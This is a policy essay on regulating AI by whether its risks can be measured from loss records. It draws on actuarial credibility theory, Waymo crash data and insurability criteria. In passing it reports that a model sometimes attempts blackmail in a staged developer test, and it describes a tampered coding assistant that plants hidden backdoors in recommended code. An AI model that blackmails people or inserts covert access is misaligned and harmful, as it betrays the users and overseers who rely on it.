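# Should AI systems be regulated differently when their risks can be measured from loss records?

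## The proposal and the difference between risk and uncertainty

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much anyone knows about the harm they do. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, have driven enough miles and had enough crashes for insurers and researchers to estimate how many crashes they will have next year. The most capable general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no comparable record for the harms people fear most, such as help with building a biological weapon, so nobody can use past losses to estimate how often those harms will occur.

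The proposal is to regulate measured and judged risks differently. A *measured risk* is one whose frequency and size someone can estimate from a record of comparable past events. A *judged risk* is one whose probability, if anyone has estimated it, rests on expert judgement, scenarios or theory. For measured risks, the law would rely on liability for harm done, compulsory insurance, and performance targets such as a maximum number of injury crashes per million miles. A company that met the target could choose its own methods. For judged risks, legal requirements would apply earlier. A developer might have to show evidence of safety before release, accept limits on what customers may do with the system, or obtain a licence. Because the rules would depend on the type of risk rather than the product, one system could fall under both sets.

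Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) already propose parts of this idea in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*. They suggest easing American rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, giving future driverless cars as an example, and tightening oversight of AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. They also want strict liability for some AI harms, meaning the victim need not prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance for some uses. For catastrophes too big to insure, they recommend larger punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. This differs from the proposal because courts award damages only after the harm has occurred.

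*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes California's SB 53 as requiring large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and their safeguards, rather than focusing on making them liable for harm. A duty to report is much milder than a licence, but it applies before anyone has suffered a loss.

Accepting the distinction between risk and uncertainty does not settle which rules should apply to each. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, draws much the same distinction but recommends nearly the opposite law. Howell argues that managing risk in advance requires knowledge of outcomes that nobody has for generative AI. On this view, some harm is inevitable while society learns, so insurance and redress suit the uncertain systems best. The proposal therefore needs a further argument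 for why ignorance calls for caution beforehand rather than compensation afterwards.

### Knight's three kinds of probability

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty to explain why businesses make profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reasoned that if everyone knew the odds of every venture, firms would treat expected losses as a cost and competition would remove the profit. He concluded that any remaining profit must come from something nobody can calculate. To isolate it, he divided probability judgements into three types.

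*A priori* probability covers games of chance. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can work out, without throwing it, that the chance of a six is one in six. *Statistical* probability covers events such as fires. To predict what share of a city's buildings will burn next year, somebody has to count past fires in similar buildings, because the answer can't be worked out from first principles. The third type, which Knight called *estimates*, covers cases with "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. Too few past decisions resemble this one closely enough for a count of successes to help.

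Estimates are easy to mistake for statistics because people express both as fractions. The manufacturer may put the chance of success at 70 per cent and also judge how far to trust that figure. Knight treated these as separate judgements and thought that action depends as much on confidence in the estimate as on the estimate itself. An AI researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent is in the same position. The number may be a sensible summary of the researcher's beliefs, but it does not measure how often such catastrophes have happened.

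In the next chapter, Knight used *risk* for measurable uncertainty and *uncertainty* for the unmeasurable kind, and economists still use these terms. *Knightian uncertainty* now means that people can imagine the possible outcomes but cannot assign them well-founded probabilities. It differs from ignorance, in which people cannot list the outcomes. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that the distinction between risk and uncertainty is valid.

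Knight thought the difference between risk and uncertainty was a matter of degree. He wrote of "all gradations" between a nearly uniform group of fire risks and a unique act of judgement, and observed that anyone can form a class of similar cases by interpreting similarity loosely enough (the problem of choosing a reference class). Even good statistics depend on a judgement that past proportions will continue to hold, and a robotaxi company has to make that judgement again when it changes its software.

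Another of Knight's qualifications has received less attention but matters more for catastrophes. He argued that when a person faces a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because knowing the odds helps mostly when there are many cases to average out. Insurers and road-safety regulators face many cases, but a disaster that could happen only once would never average out, even if someone knew its probability exactly.

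### Keynes's missing ship and Ellsberg's urns

The British economist John Maynard Keynes reached a similar position in the same year, 1921, and went further in one respect. He held that many probabilities have no numerical value, and that people sometimes cannot say which of two is larger. He did not think underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, disproved this by quoting a price on almost anything. His example was the *Waratah*, a ship that had disappeared in South African waters. The rates for reinsuring it rose as time passed, fell when search vessels set out, rose when someone found unidentified wreckage, and fell again when people remembered a ship that had once drifted for two months and survived. Quotes went from 75 to 83 to 78 per cent. Keynes doubted that any of these was a reasoned measure of the ship's chances. An underwriter only needs a premium comfortably above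 the likely loss, so an insurer's willingness to quote for an AI risk does not prove that anyone has measured it.

Keynes also separated the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the evidence behind it, roughly the amount of relevant evidence. New evidence always adds weight, but it may raise or lower the probability. Sixteen years later, in *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) gave examples of increasing uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. He wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

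Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, illustrated the point with a bet. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. The first has an unknown mix and the second has 50 of each. A player chooses an urn and wins $100 for drawing a red ball. Most of the people Ellsberg asked chose the second urn. He then offered $100 for drawing a black ball instead, and most chose the second urn again.

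No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring the second urn when betting on red implies that the player thinks red has less than a 50 per cent chance in the first urn, and preferring it when betting on black implies the same about black. But every ball in the first urn is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100 per cent. The player is evidently responding to how well each urn's contents are known, as well as to the odds.

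This pattern violates the standard theory of rational choice at the time, which the statistician Leonard Savage had set out as a list of axioms. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people don't follow those axioms in such cases and don't wish to. The people he tested included leading economists and Savage himself, who also broke the axioms. A minority consistently preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable. So the bets, which involve $100 rather than public safety, are decent evidence that thoughtful people treat known and unknown odds differently, but weak evidence that caution is the right response to unknown odds.

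### How insurance makes losses predictable

Insurance is the main institution that relies on what Knight called statistical probability. Each customer pays a *premium*, a fixed sum for a period of cover, and the insurer pays the losses of the few who have them. Combining many separate risks in this way, called *pooling*, works because their total is more predictable than any one of them. Knight borrowed the example of champagne makers, who cannot say which bottles will burst but know roughly what proportion will, so they include breakage in the price like any other cost. To find the rate of loss, an insurer needs a count of losses and a measure of *exposure*, the amount of activity over which the losses occurred, such as miles driven or policies in force for a year.

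In August 2026 Gen Re, a company that insures insurers, published a worked example. A hypothetical insurer sells 10,000 policies against cyber-attacks at an average premium of $15,000, which brings in $150 million a year. About 2 per cent of customers suffer a contained incident each year, such as ransomware on one network, at an average cost of $250,000. The insurer expects 200 claims and $50 million in losses a year.

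That forecast is useful because the pool is large. If incidents strike customers independently, the number of claims should fall between about 170 and 230 in nineteen years out of twenty. An insurer with only 100 such customers would expect two claims, but a year with none or with four would not be unusual. The 2 per cent figure is of very little help in predicting whether a single customer will have an incident in a given year.

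In Gen Re's next version of the example, 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and an attacker tampers with its underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden way in. Insurers have no record of such an event, so they can't estimate its frequency. Each policy pays out at most $2 million, so the insurer can say only that the loss could not exceed $8 billion, more than fifty times a year's premiums. Pooling would fail even if the insurer knew the probability, because the losses all come at once.

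### Three systems

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The paper also cites an insurance comparison by Di Lillo and colleagues, covering 25.3 million of Waymo's miles, in which property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers and bodily injury claims 92 per cent lower. Most accidents are small, and someone whose car is hit by a robotaxi usually knows it happened and whom to claim against.

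The exposure figures are less complete than the crash reports. American operators have to report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, but only some of them publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that this limits studies of crash rates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate the American total for 2025 by scaling up from Waymo's own milestones. It estimated about 187 million miles, and a fall in the incident rate from roughly 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025.

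Employers use CV-screening tools to rank or filter job applications before a person reads them. The typical harm is that a tool rejects someone who should have had an interview, perhaps because it penalises a gap in employment or something that correlates with age, sex or ethnicity. Rejected applicants seldom know that software made the decision, or how other applicants fared, and few file a claim. If a tool handles 50,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, 500 people have a real grievance, but the employer's insurance records may well contain no claims.

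A frontier general-purpose model is among the most capable AI models in existence. People use it for writing, programming, research and much else, and it makes ordinary mistakes in all of them, such as inventing a legal citation or introducing a bug into a payment system. People also fear that it could cause catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists the collapse of critical infrastructure, systemic economic disruption, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. Since no catastrophe of this kind has occurred, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that governance cannot rest on probabilistic risk assessment alone. The paper sets aside whether the catastrophe is likely and considers whether the uncertainty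 is large enough to deserve sustained study.

### How likely, how bad, how well known

People debating AI regulation often conflate how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how well anyone knows either. These three vary independently. A burst champagne bottle is a common, trivial and well-documented loss. A very large asteroid impact is extremely unlikely and would be catastrophic, yet astronomers can estimate its frequency fairly well from craters and sky surveys.

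Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected loss, but that figure does not show how strong the evidence behind it is. Suppose two AI products each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing $100 million in damage, so that each has an expected loss of $1 million a year. For one product, the 1 per cent comes from a long record across thousands of installations, while for the other it is the middle value of expert guesses that run from 0.01 per cent to 20 per cent. Another year of data would hardly change the first estimate but could change the second a hundredfold. The two estimates therefore differ in what Keynes meant by the weight of evidence. This difference gives a regulator some reason to treat the products differently, though it does not settle which should face the stricter rule.

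The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *‘We simply do not know’* that regulators can often say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another even when they cannot assign a probability to either. He also describes *bounded* uncertainty, in which analysts know, for example, that the chance of a disaster is between 1 and 5 per cent, but nothing more. Bounded uncertainty can range from nearly a measured risk, when the band is very narrow, to almost complete ignorance, when the band runs from 1 to 99 per cent.

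The proposal sorts AI risks only by whether they can be measured from loss records. Taken literally, this means a deadly but well-recorded hazard would fall under liability and insurance, while a minor harm that nobody has ever counted would fall under rules requiring prior evidence and licences. A supporter who dislikes that result has to sort risks by severity as well.

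## What makes a risk measurable from its record

A loss record supports a yearly estimate only when six conditions hold. The people who keep it must agree on what counts as a loss event, and they must count exposure as well as losses. There must be enough events to distinguish the underlying rate from chance. Victims or companies must report every event, or a known share of them. The past cases must resemble future ones, and the causes of the losses must stay roughly the same from the recorded period through the forecast period.

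Insurance for human drivers meets all six fairly well. Insurers can count millions of claims, and people drive this year much as they did last year. Among AI systems, robotaxis probably come closest, though their record is weaker in some respects than their total mileage suggests.

### Events, exposure and reporting

A fleet's accident rate depends on what people count. Waymo's cars had about 5.4 crashes per million miles in reports to the federal road-safety regulator, which cover crashes regardless of fault. They had about 0.43 liability claims per million miles in the insurance study by Di Lillo and colleagues, a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* warns insurers not to substitute one rate for the other. If a law allowed two "incidents" per million miles without defining the word,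 the same fleet would exceed the limit if regulators counted reported crashes but meet it if they counted liability claims.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, had to decide which crashes to count before it could compare robotaxis with human drivers. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers took the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They discarded about a quarter because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or the incident wasn't really a crash. That left 736 crashes, some as slight as a car scraping its underside entering a car park. The researchers judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police.

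Waymo vehicles accounted for 89 of those more serious crashes and Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, for 50. Nobody can tell from these counts which company was safer, because Cruise didn't publish its mileage. Fifty crashes would be a much worse record over five million miles than over 100 million.

Incomplete reporting affects the human crash figures more than Waymo's. About a third of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so police records alone make people look like safer drivers than they are. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for this. Without that adjustment, its 2026 figure of 82 per cent fewer injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable, but it is based on national estimates, and under-reporting may differ between cities.

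### How many claims are enough

Actuaries have a standard way to decide whether a record is large enough to use on its own. Suppose an insurer expects *n* claims in a year. If the claims are independent, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of separate accidents, with a standard deviation of √n. When *n* is large, the distribution is close to a bell curve, so the count falls within 1.645√n of *n* in 90 per cent of years.

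The insurer now chooses how much error to tolerate, say 5 per cent of *n*. The record is large enough when the likely error is no bigger than the tolerated one:

1.645√n ≤ 0.05n

Dividing both sides by 0.05√n gives √n ≥ 1.645/0.05, or 32.9, and squaring gives

n ≥ (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

A record of that size earns *full credibility*, meaning that the insurer can set its estimate from the record and ignore everything else.

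Both percentages are conventions, so a legislator who wrote "statistically credible" into a statute would still have to choose them. An insurer that accepts being within 10 per cent needs only 271 claims, while one that wants 99 per cent confidence of being within 2.5 per cent needs about 10,600. The formula also covers only the number of claims. Estimating their total cost takes more claims if their sizes vary a lot. When the standard deviation of claim size is twice the average, the requirement rises from 1,082 to about 5,400.

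Smaller records earn partial credibility. The insurer gives its own record a weight Z, between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining 1 − Z to a prior estimate, such as the average for similar customers:

estimate = Z × (rate in the record) + (1 − Z) × (prior estimate)

To find Z, the insurer shrinks the record's influence until its random error is back within the tolerated amount. That means solving Z × 1.645√n = 0.05n, which gives the *square-root rule*:

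Z = √(n/1,082)

With 271 claims the weight is 0.5. Doubling it takes four times as many claims, so the first few hundred claims add most of the credibility.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A new system may have no recorded losses, in which case the square root of the loss count is zero and can't be used to estimate the uncertainty. Statisticians then use the *rule of three*. If the chance of a loss on each trial is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible value of *p*, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small *p*, that value is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

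Waymo (2023) announced that its cars had driven more than 3.8 million miles without a bodily injury claim. The rule of three puts the upper bound on their claim rate at 3/3.8, or about 0.79 claims per million miles. Human drivers in the larger study by Di Lillo and colleagues had about one claim per million miles, so Waymo's record was just long enough to suggest that its cars were safer, but far too short to show by how much.

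Death rates take much longer to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research organisation RAND used the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate) to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. This is the same credibility formula with different percentages, since (1.96/0.2)² is about 96, the number of deaths expected over that distance at the national rate.

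Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million miles, but the RAND figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, and the difference between three and one could easily be luck. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately, and groups them with serious-injury crashes.

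### Two claims in 25.3 million miles

The comparison by Di Lillo and colleagues is based on nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims against Waymo. A 92 per cent reduction in injury claims implies that human drivers would have had about 25 such claims over the same distance.

Two claims are enough to show a difference from a benchmark of 25. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of seeing two claims or fewer would be about one in 200 million. Luck is therefore not a serious explanation for the result, but the benchmark could be wrong, or the cars may not have driven on comparable roads.

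The same two claims count for very little in pricing, because the square-root rule gives them a weight of √(2/1,082), or about 0.04. An insurer who applied the rule mechanically, with the human rate as the prior estimate, would set a price for 0.95 injury claims per million miles, although the fleet's recorded rate is 0.08. That would be a bad price, because the rule ignores how much the record and the prior estimate differ. A sensible actuary would look for a better prior.

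The low weight does reflect real uncertainty, though, because two observed claims are consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 over that distance. That whole range is far below 25, so the fleet is safer than people, but the top of the range is thirty times the bottom, and an insurer has to charge a single price. A safe fleet also builds credibility slowly. At two injury claims per 25.3 million miles, Waymo would have to drive nearly 14 billion miles to reach 1,082 claims.

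Whether a risk counts as measured depends partly on how the measurement will be used. A regulator who only wants to know whether robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers had enough data years ago, but one who wants a levy that matches the expected loss to within 5 per cent may never have enough.

Actuaries also disagree about how to calculate the weight. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies the Bühlmann–Straub method to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. The method uses Z = w/(w + K), where *w* is exposure and *K* is the ratio of random variation within each city to real differences between cities. The more the cities truly differ, the smaller *K* is and the more each city's own record counts. Phoenix, with about 47 million miles, gets a weight of 0.46, and Austin, with about 7 million, gets 0.12. Austin's own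 rate was 10.15 crashes per million miles, but its low weight pulls the estimate down to 6.12, close to the four-city average of 5.59. The square-root rule would give Austin's 74 crashes a weight of 0.26, more than twice as much.

### The 2026 record and the choice of reference class

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, Waymo's cars had roughly 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had over 1,000. IIHS used its own method and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million earlier miles, though it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

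Each of these percentages depends on a *reference class*, the past cases that someone treats as similar enough to estimate the chance of the next one. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rates are very different (6.71 and 2.49), so the reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. Comparing San Francisco robotaxis with Los Angeles drivers would give 73 per cent. That comparison would be an obvious mistake, but an analyst could reasonably compare robotaxis with all local drivers, sober drivers or drivers of new cars. When Di Lillo and colleagues used drivers of the latest cars, the reduction in injury claims fell slightly, from 92 to 90 per cent.

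The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised basing a forecast on the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrowing a class makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them. A forecast for a robotaxi on a wet night in Miami would ideally use data from wet nights in Miami, but there may have been only six crashes on those nights. IIHS had this problem in Austin, where its small sample put Waymo's overall crash rate 4 per cent above that of human drivers, compared with 76 per cent below in Phoenix.

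A self-driving car service has no record in a city it has just entered, so its risk there must be estimated from its record in other cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* tests this approach by forecasting Waymo's crash rate in Miami, giving most weight to cities with similar streets. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250. On the day the service opened, a regulator in Miami would have had a forecast too wide to be of much use as a measurement of risk, even though Waymo already had one of the best safety records in the AI industry.

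### Software updates and freeways

The population of human drivers changes slowly, but a robotaxi company can change the driving software in its whole fleet overnight. Its existing loss record then comes from software it no longer uses.

A faulty software update can be hard to see in a fleet's overall crash rate. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles at 0.60 injury crashes per million, and an update doubles the rate to 1.20. After another 10 million miles, the overall rate has risen only to 0.62. Waymo's published figures combine its software releases because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes for each release. Outsiders can't easily separate the releases either, because public crash reports distinguish only three versions of Waymo's software, and one version accounts for about 99 per cent of the 648 crashes.

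Instability is a manageable problem for common harms but a severe one for rare harms, because a change in the rate of a rare harm takes longer to detect. Waymo drove roughly 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so it should expect about ten injury crashes a month. If an update doubled that to twenty, the company would notice within weeks, since chance alone would produce twenty or more in a month less than once in 200 months. Crashes with serious injuries are much rarer, at about two a year on the same mileage. Four or more would happen by chance about one year in seven, so a doubling could go unnoticed for a long time.

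Freeways were a harder test. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after finding that its driverless operations there posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in the state that year. Three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, listed freeway rides in five of the company's 13 operating areas.

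Waymo then issued two safety recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the entire fleet. The company had already recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June for driving past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. The hazard of cars entering closed roadways had therefore either persisted after the June recall or returned.

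An insurer looking at claims would not have seen the closed-lane fault, because Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from it, as The Machine Record noted in *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The 82 per cent figure covers only ordinary streets because the company has too few freeway miles to analyse. The state acted on a judgement about what could happen when a car enters a work zone at freeway speed. It seems reasonable to me to have done so before anyone was hurt.

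Under the proposal, Waymo's driving on city streets would count as a measured risk and its driving on freeways as a judged one. The law would then have to classify activities within a single product and reclassify them whenever the company expanded. Regulators could also count near misses, such as entries into closed lanes per million freeway miles. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they give an earlier warning, but someone still has to judge how many would end in a crash.

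A software fix also does not prove that the rate has changed. On 6 November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether a 2025 recall had kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was fully installed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Here too, Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

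### CV-screening tools and incident databases

A CV-screening tool logs every application, so exposure is easy to count, but the losses are missing from the record. In the earlier example of 50,000 applications a year, an analyst who took the absence of claims to mean no harm could use the rule of three to conclude that the error rate was at most 3/50,000, or 0.006 per cent. The true rate, 1 per cent, is more than 160 times higher. The arithmetic is correct but the data leave out the losses, so more data of the same kind would increase the analyst's confidence without correcting the estimate.

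An employer or regulator could still measure some of this harm by testing for it. Researchers can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent age or ethnicity, and count how often the tool treats the two differently. This gives them both the number of events and the exposure, measured in pairs submitted, without waiting for anyone to complain. The risk is unmeasured mainly because nobody has had to measure it, which is a weak reason to treat it like a catastrophic risk that can't be measured.

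AI incident databases have the opposite gap, since they count incidents but don't measure exposure. The AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collect cases largely from news reports. These cases are useful for learning how systems fail, but the counts can't show how the rate of failure is changing. If reported chatbot incidents doubled in a year while use tripled, the count would rise even though the rate per use had fallen by a third. Press attention can also change the count when the systems haven't changed.

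Even with full cooperation from AI companies, it isn't obvious what the unit of exposure should be. A mile is a reasonable unit for a car, but the uses of a general-purpose model range from a conversation about recipes to an hour of unsupervised work on a bank's software, so a count of uses is a poor measure of danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of incidents with an index of usage, and discusses biases in both. It also calls for a shared database combining public reports with insurers' private ones, and for compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. These would improve the incident counts, but calculating a rate would still require usage figures.

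A good record would also go out of date quickly. According to the same report, the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. At that rate, last year's claims would involve agents that people trusted with much smaller jobs. Developers' own tests are more up to date, but they are not loss experience, as Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI*. A test can show that a model will sometimes attempt blackmail in a staged scenario, but not how often anyone will lose money because of it.

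None of the catastrophes that people fear from frontier models has happened, but the record covers only a few years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If each of the four years since then counts as one trial, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 53 per cent on the annual probability of such a catastrophe. That bound rules out almost no estimate that anyone holds, and it rests on the assumption that the models of 2026 are no more dangerous than those of 2022.

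## What makes a risk insurable, and how insurers treat AI

Insurers cover some risks that have almost no loss record and refuse others whose frequency they know well. *Insurability*, meaning whether a private insurer can cover a risk on workable terms, also depends on how bad the worst loss could be, whether many claims would arrive at once, and how much customers can hide from the insurer. A regulator therefore can't reliably tell which risks have been measured by looking at what insurers sell.

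### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers usually assess a new kind of risk with a checklist that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an international body of insurance companies, applied it to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Its report, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), covers only risks to companies and leaves wider harms to society, such as election deepfakes, for separate study. The table summarises its findings.

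| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Finding on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses happen by chance, at a rate someone can identify | Hard to judge when nobody has systematically validated the system |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could pay for the worst case | Faulty code could disrupt services across an economy |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Fines or misinformation could make typical claims large |
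| Loss frequency | Enough losses among similar customers to estimate a rate | Little data now, but enough losses in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers don't know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check the risks or how customers manage them |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers losses and costs, and customers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes up prices, which hurts small firms most |
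| Acceptable limits | The maximum payout is high enough to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

The first five criteria are actuarial, the next two concern the market for cover, and the last two concern society. A longer loss record would help an insurer assess the randomness, frequency and average size of losses. It would help less with the maximum possible loss, since the worst event may be larger than any recorded so far.

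### The verdicts on generative AI

Jia and colleagues gave each criterion one of three grades, the worst of which marks a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. They consider maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry the most serious problems. Loss frequency isn't among them, although people often blame AI's insurance problems on a lack of data.

Second-hand accounts of these verdicts disagree. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists loss frequency among the three failures in its opening judgements, but later replaces it with average loss. The difference matters for the proposal because a shortage of losses would ease with time, but time wouldn't shrink the largest possible loss or let an insurer see how a customer uses AI.

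The verdict on average loss is probably the easiest to dispute. CSIS supports it with losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to $25 million for the engineering firm Arup, which fell for a deepfake of its executives, and $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. CSIS attributes all of these to AI confidently generating false content. But Arup was the victim of a fraud, and Anthropic's case was about pirated books in its training data. Some of the spread therefore comes from grouping very different losses together. An insurer that covered only chatbot errors might find a much narrower range.

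Jia and colleagues call their grading "inherently subjective" and offer it as a basis for discussion. They had no claims data to test it against. They surveyed demand among 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance. Over 90 per cent wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Jia and colleagues advise caution about the two-thirds figure because it is surprisingly high.

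They also find that traditional AI, which sorts, predicts or classifies within a narrow task, is relatively insurable because its errors are more predictable and the law on who pays for them is clearer. Their distinction resembles the proposal's, but it depends on the type of technology rather than on whether anyone has a loss record.

A CV-screening tool that only ranks applications is traditional AI, and CSIS reports that employment practices insurance still covers discrimination claims involving AI hiring tools. Insurers can offer this cover even though hardly anyone has counted the people such tools wrongly reject, because insurers pay for claims and few rejected applicants make one.

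The low number of claims might not last. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND list "legal shock" among the ways AI claims could accumulate, in a September 2026 study described by Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. A court ruling or enforcement action could make a common practice unlawful at many companies at once. Every employer using the same screening tool might then face claims for years of past rejections, which the insurer could not have predicted from its record of few claims.

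### Cover without a loss record

When American insurers began covering commercial nuclear plants in the 1950s, they had almost no accidents to learn from. They shared the risk through a pool, which inspected each site and added surcharges for plants it considered more dangerous. A 1981 study calculated that the premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). The government's Rasmussen Report had estimated once in 20,000, a rate fifty times lower. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites a 1992 analysis of actual accidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate.

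This is good evidence that people can sensibly price a risk estimated by judgment, and that commercial insurers may do it better than an official study. It is weaker evidence that the insurers knew the true rate. Premiums normally include a margin for expenses and uncertainty, so a high implied rate may reflect caution as much as knowledge, as with Keynes's underwriters. At a rate of once in 400 reactor-years, a hundred reactors would have one damaged core every four years, which is more often than has happened at American plants.

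The pool's policies also had limits, and the government provided a backstop for larger losses. The insurers therefore priced only the first part of a nuclear loss, which is easier than pricing all of it. Trout finds that the pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has not risen substantially since 1957.

Cyber insurance is a more recent test. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world and cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Insurers judge their pricing by the *loss ratio*, claims paid divided by premiums earned, and usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent. The 2017 loss ratio for cyber insurance was 32.4 per cent, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable through 2019. Trout concludes that insurers had allowed for attacks of this size.

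That conclusion may be too generous. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, note that the term *silent cyber* came into use after NotPetya to describe cyber losses that fell on policies written for other hazards. A loss ratio for cyber policies leaves those losses out. Trout also acknowledges that cyber insurers stayed profitable partly through exclusions and low limits for catastrophes.

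Insurers did worse with the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Until then they had usually included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. For O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

The COVID-19 pandemic hit some insurers harder than others. Life insurers had modelled pandemics for years and came through fairly well. Insurers covering business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns, and courts ruled that some of their policies covered pandemics. Cyber insurers also had unexpectedly heavy losses in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting remote working and public fear.

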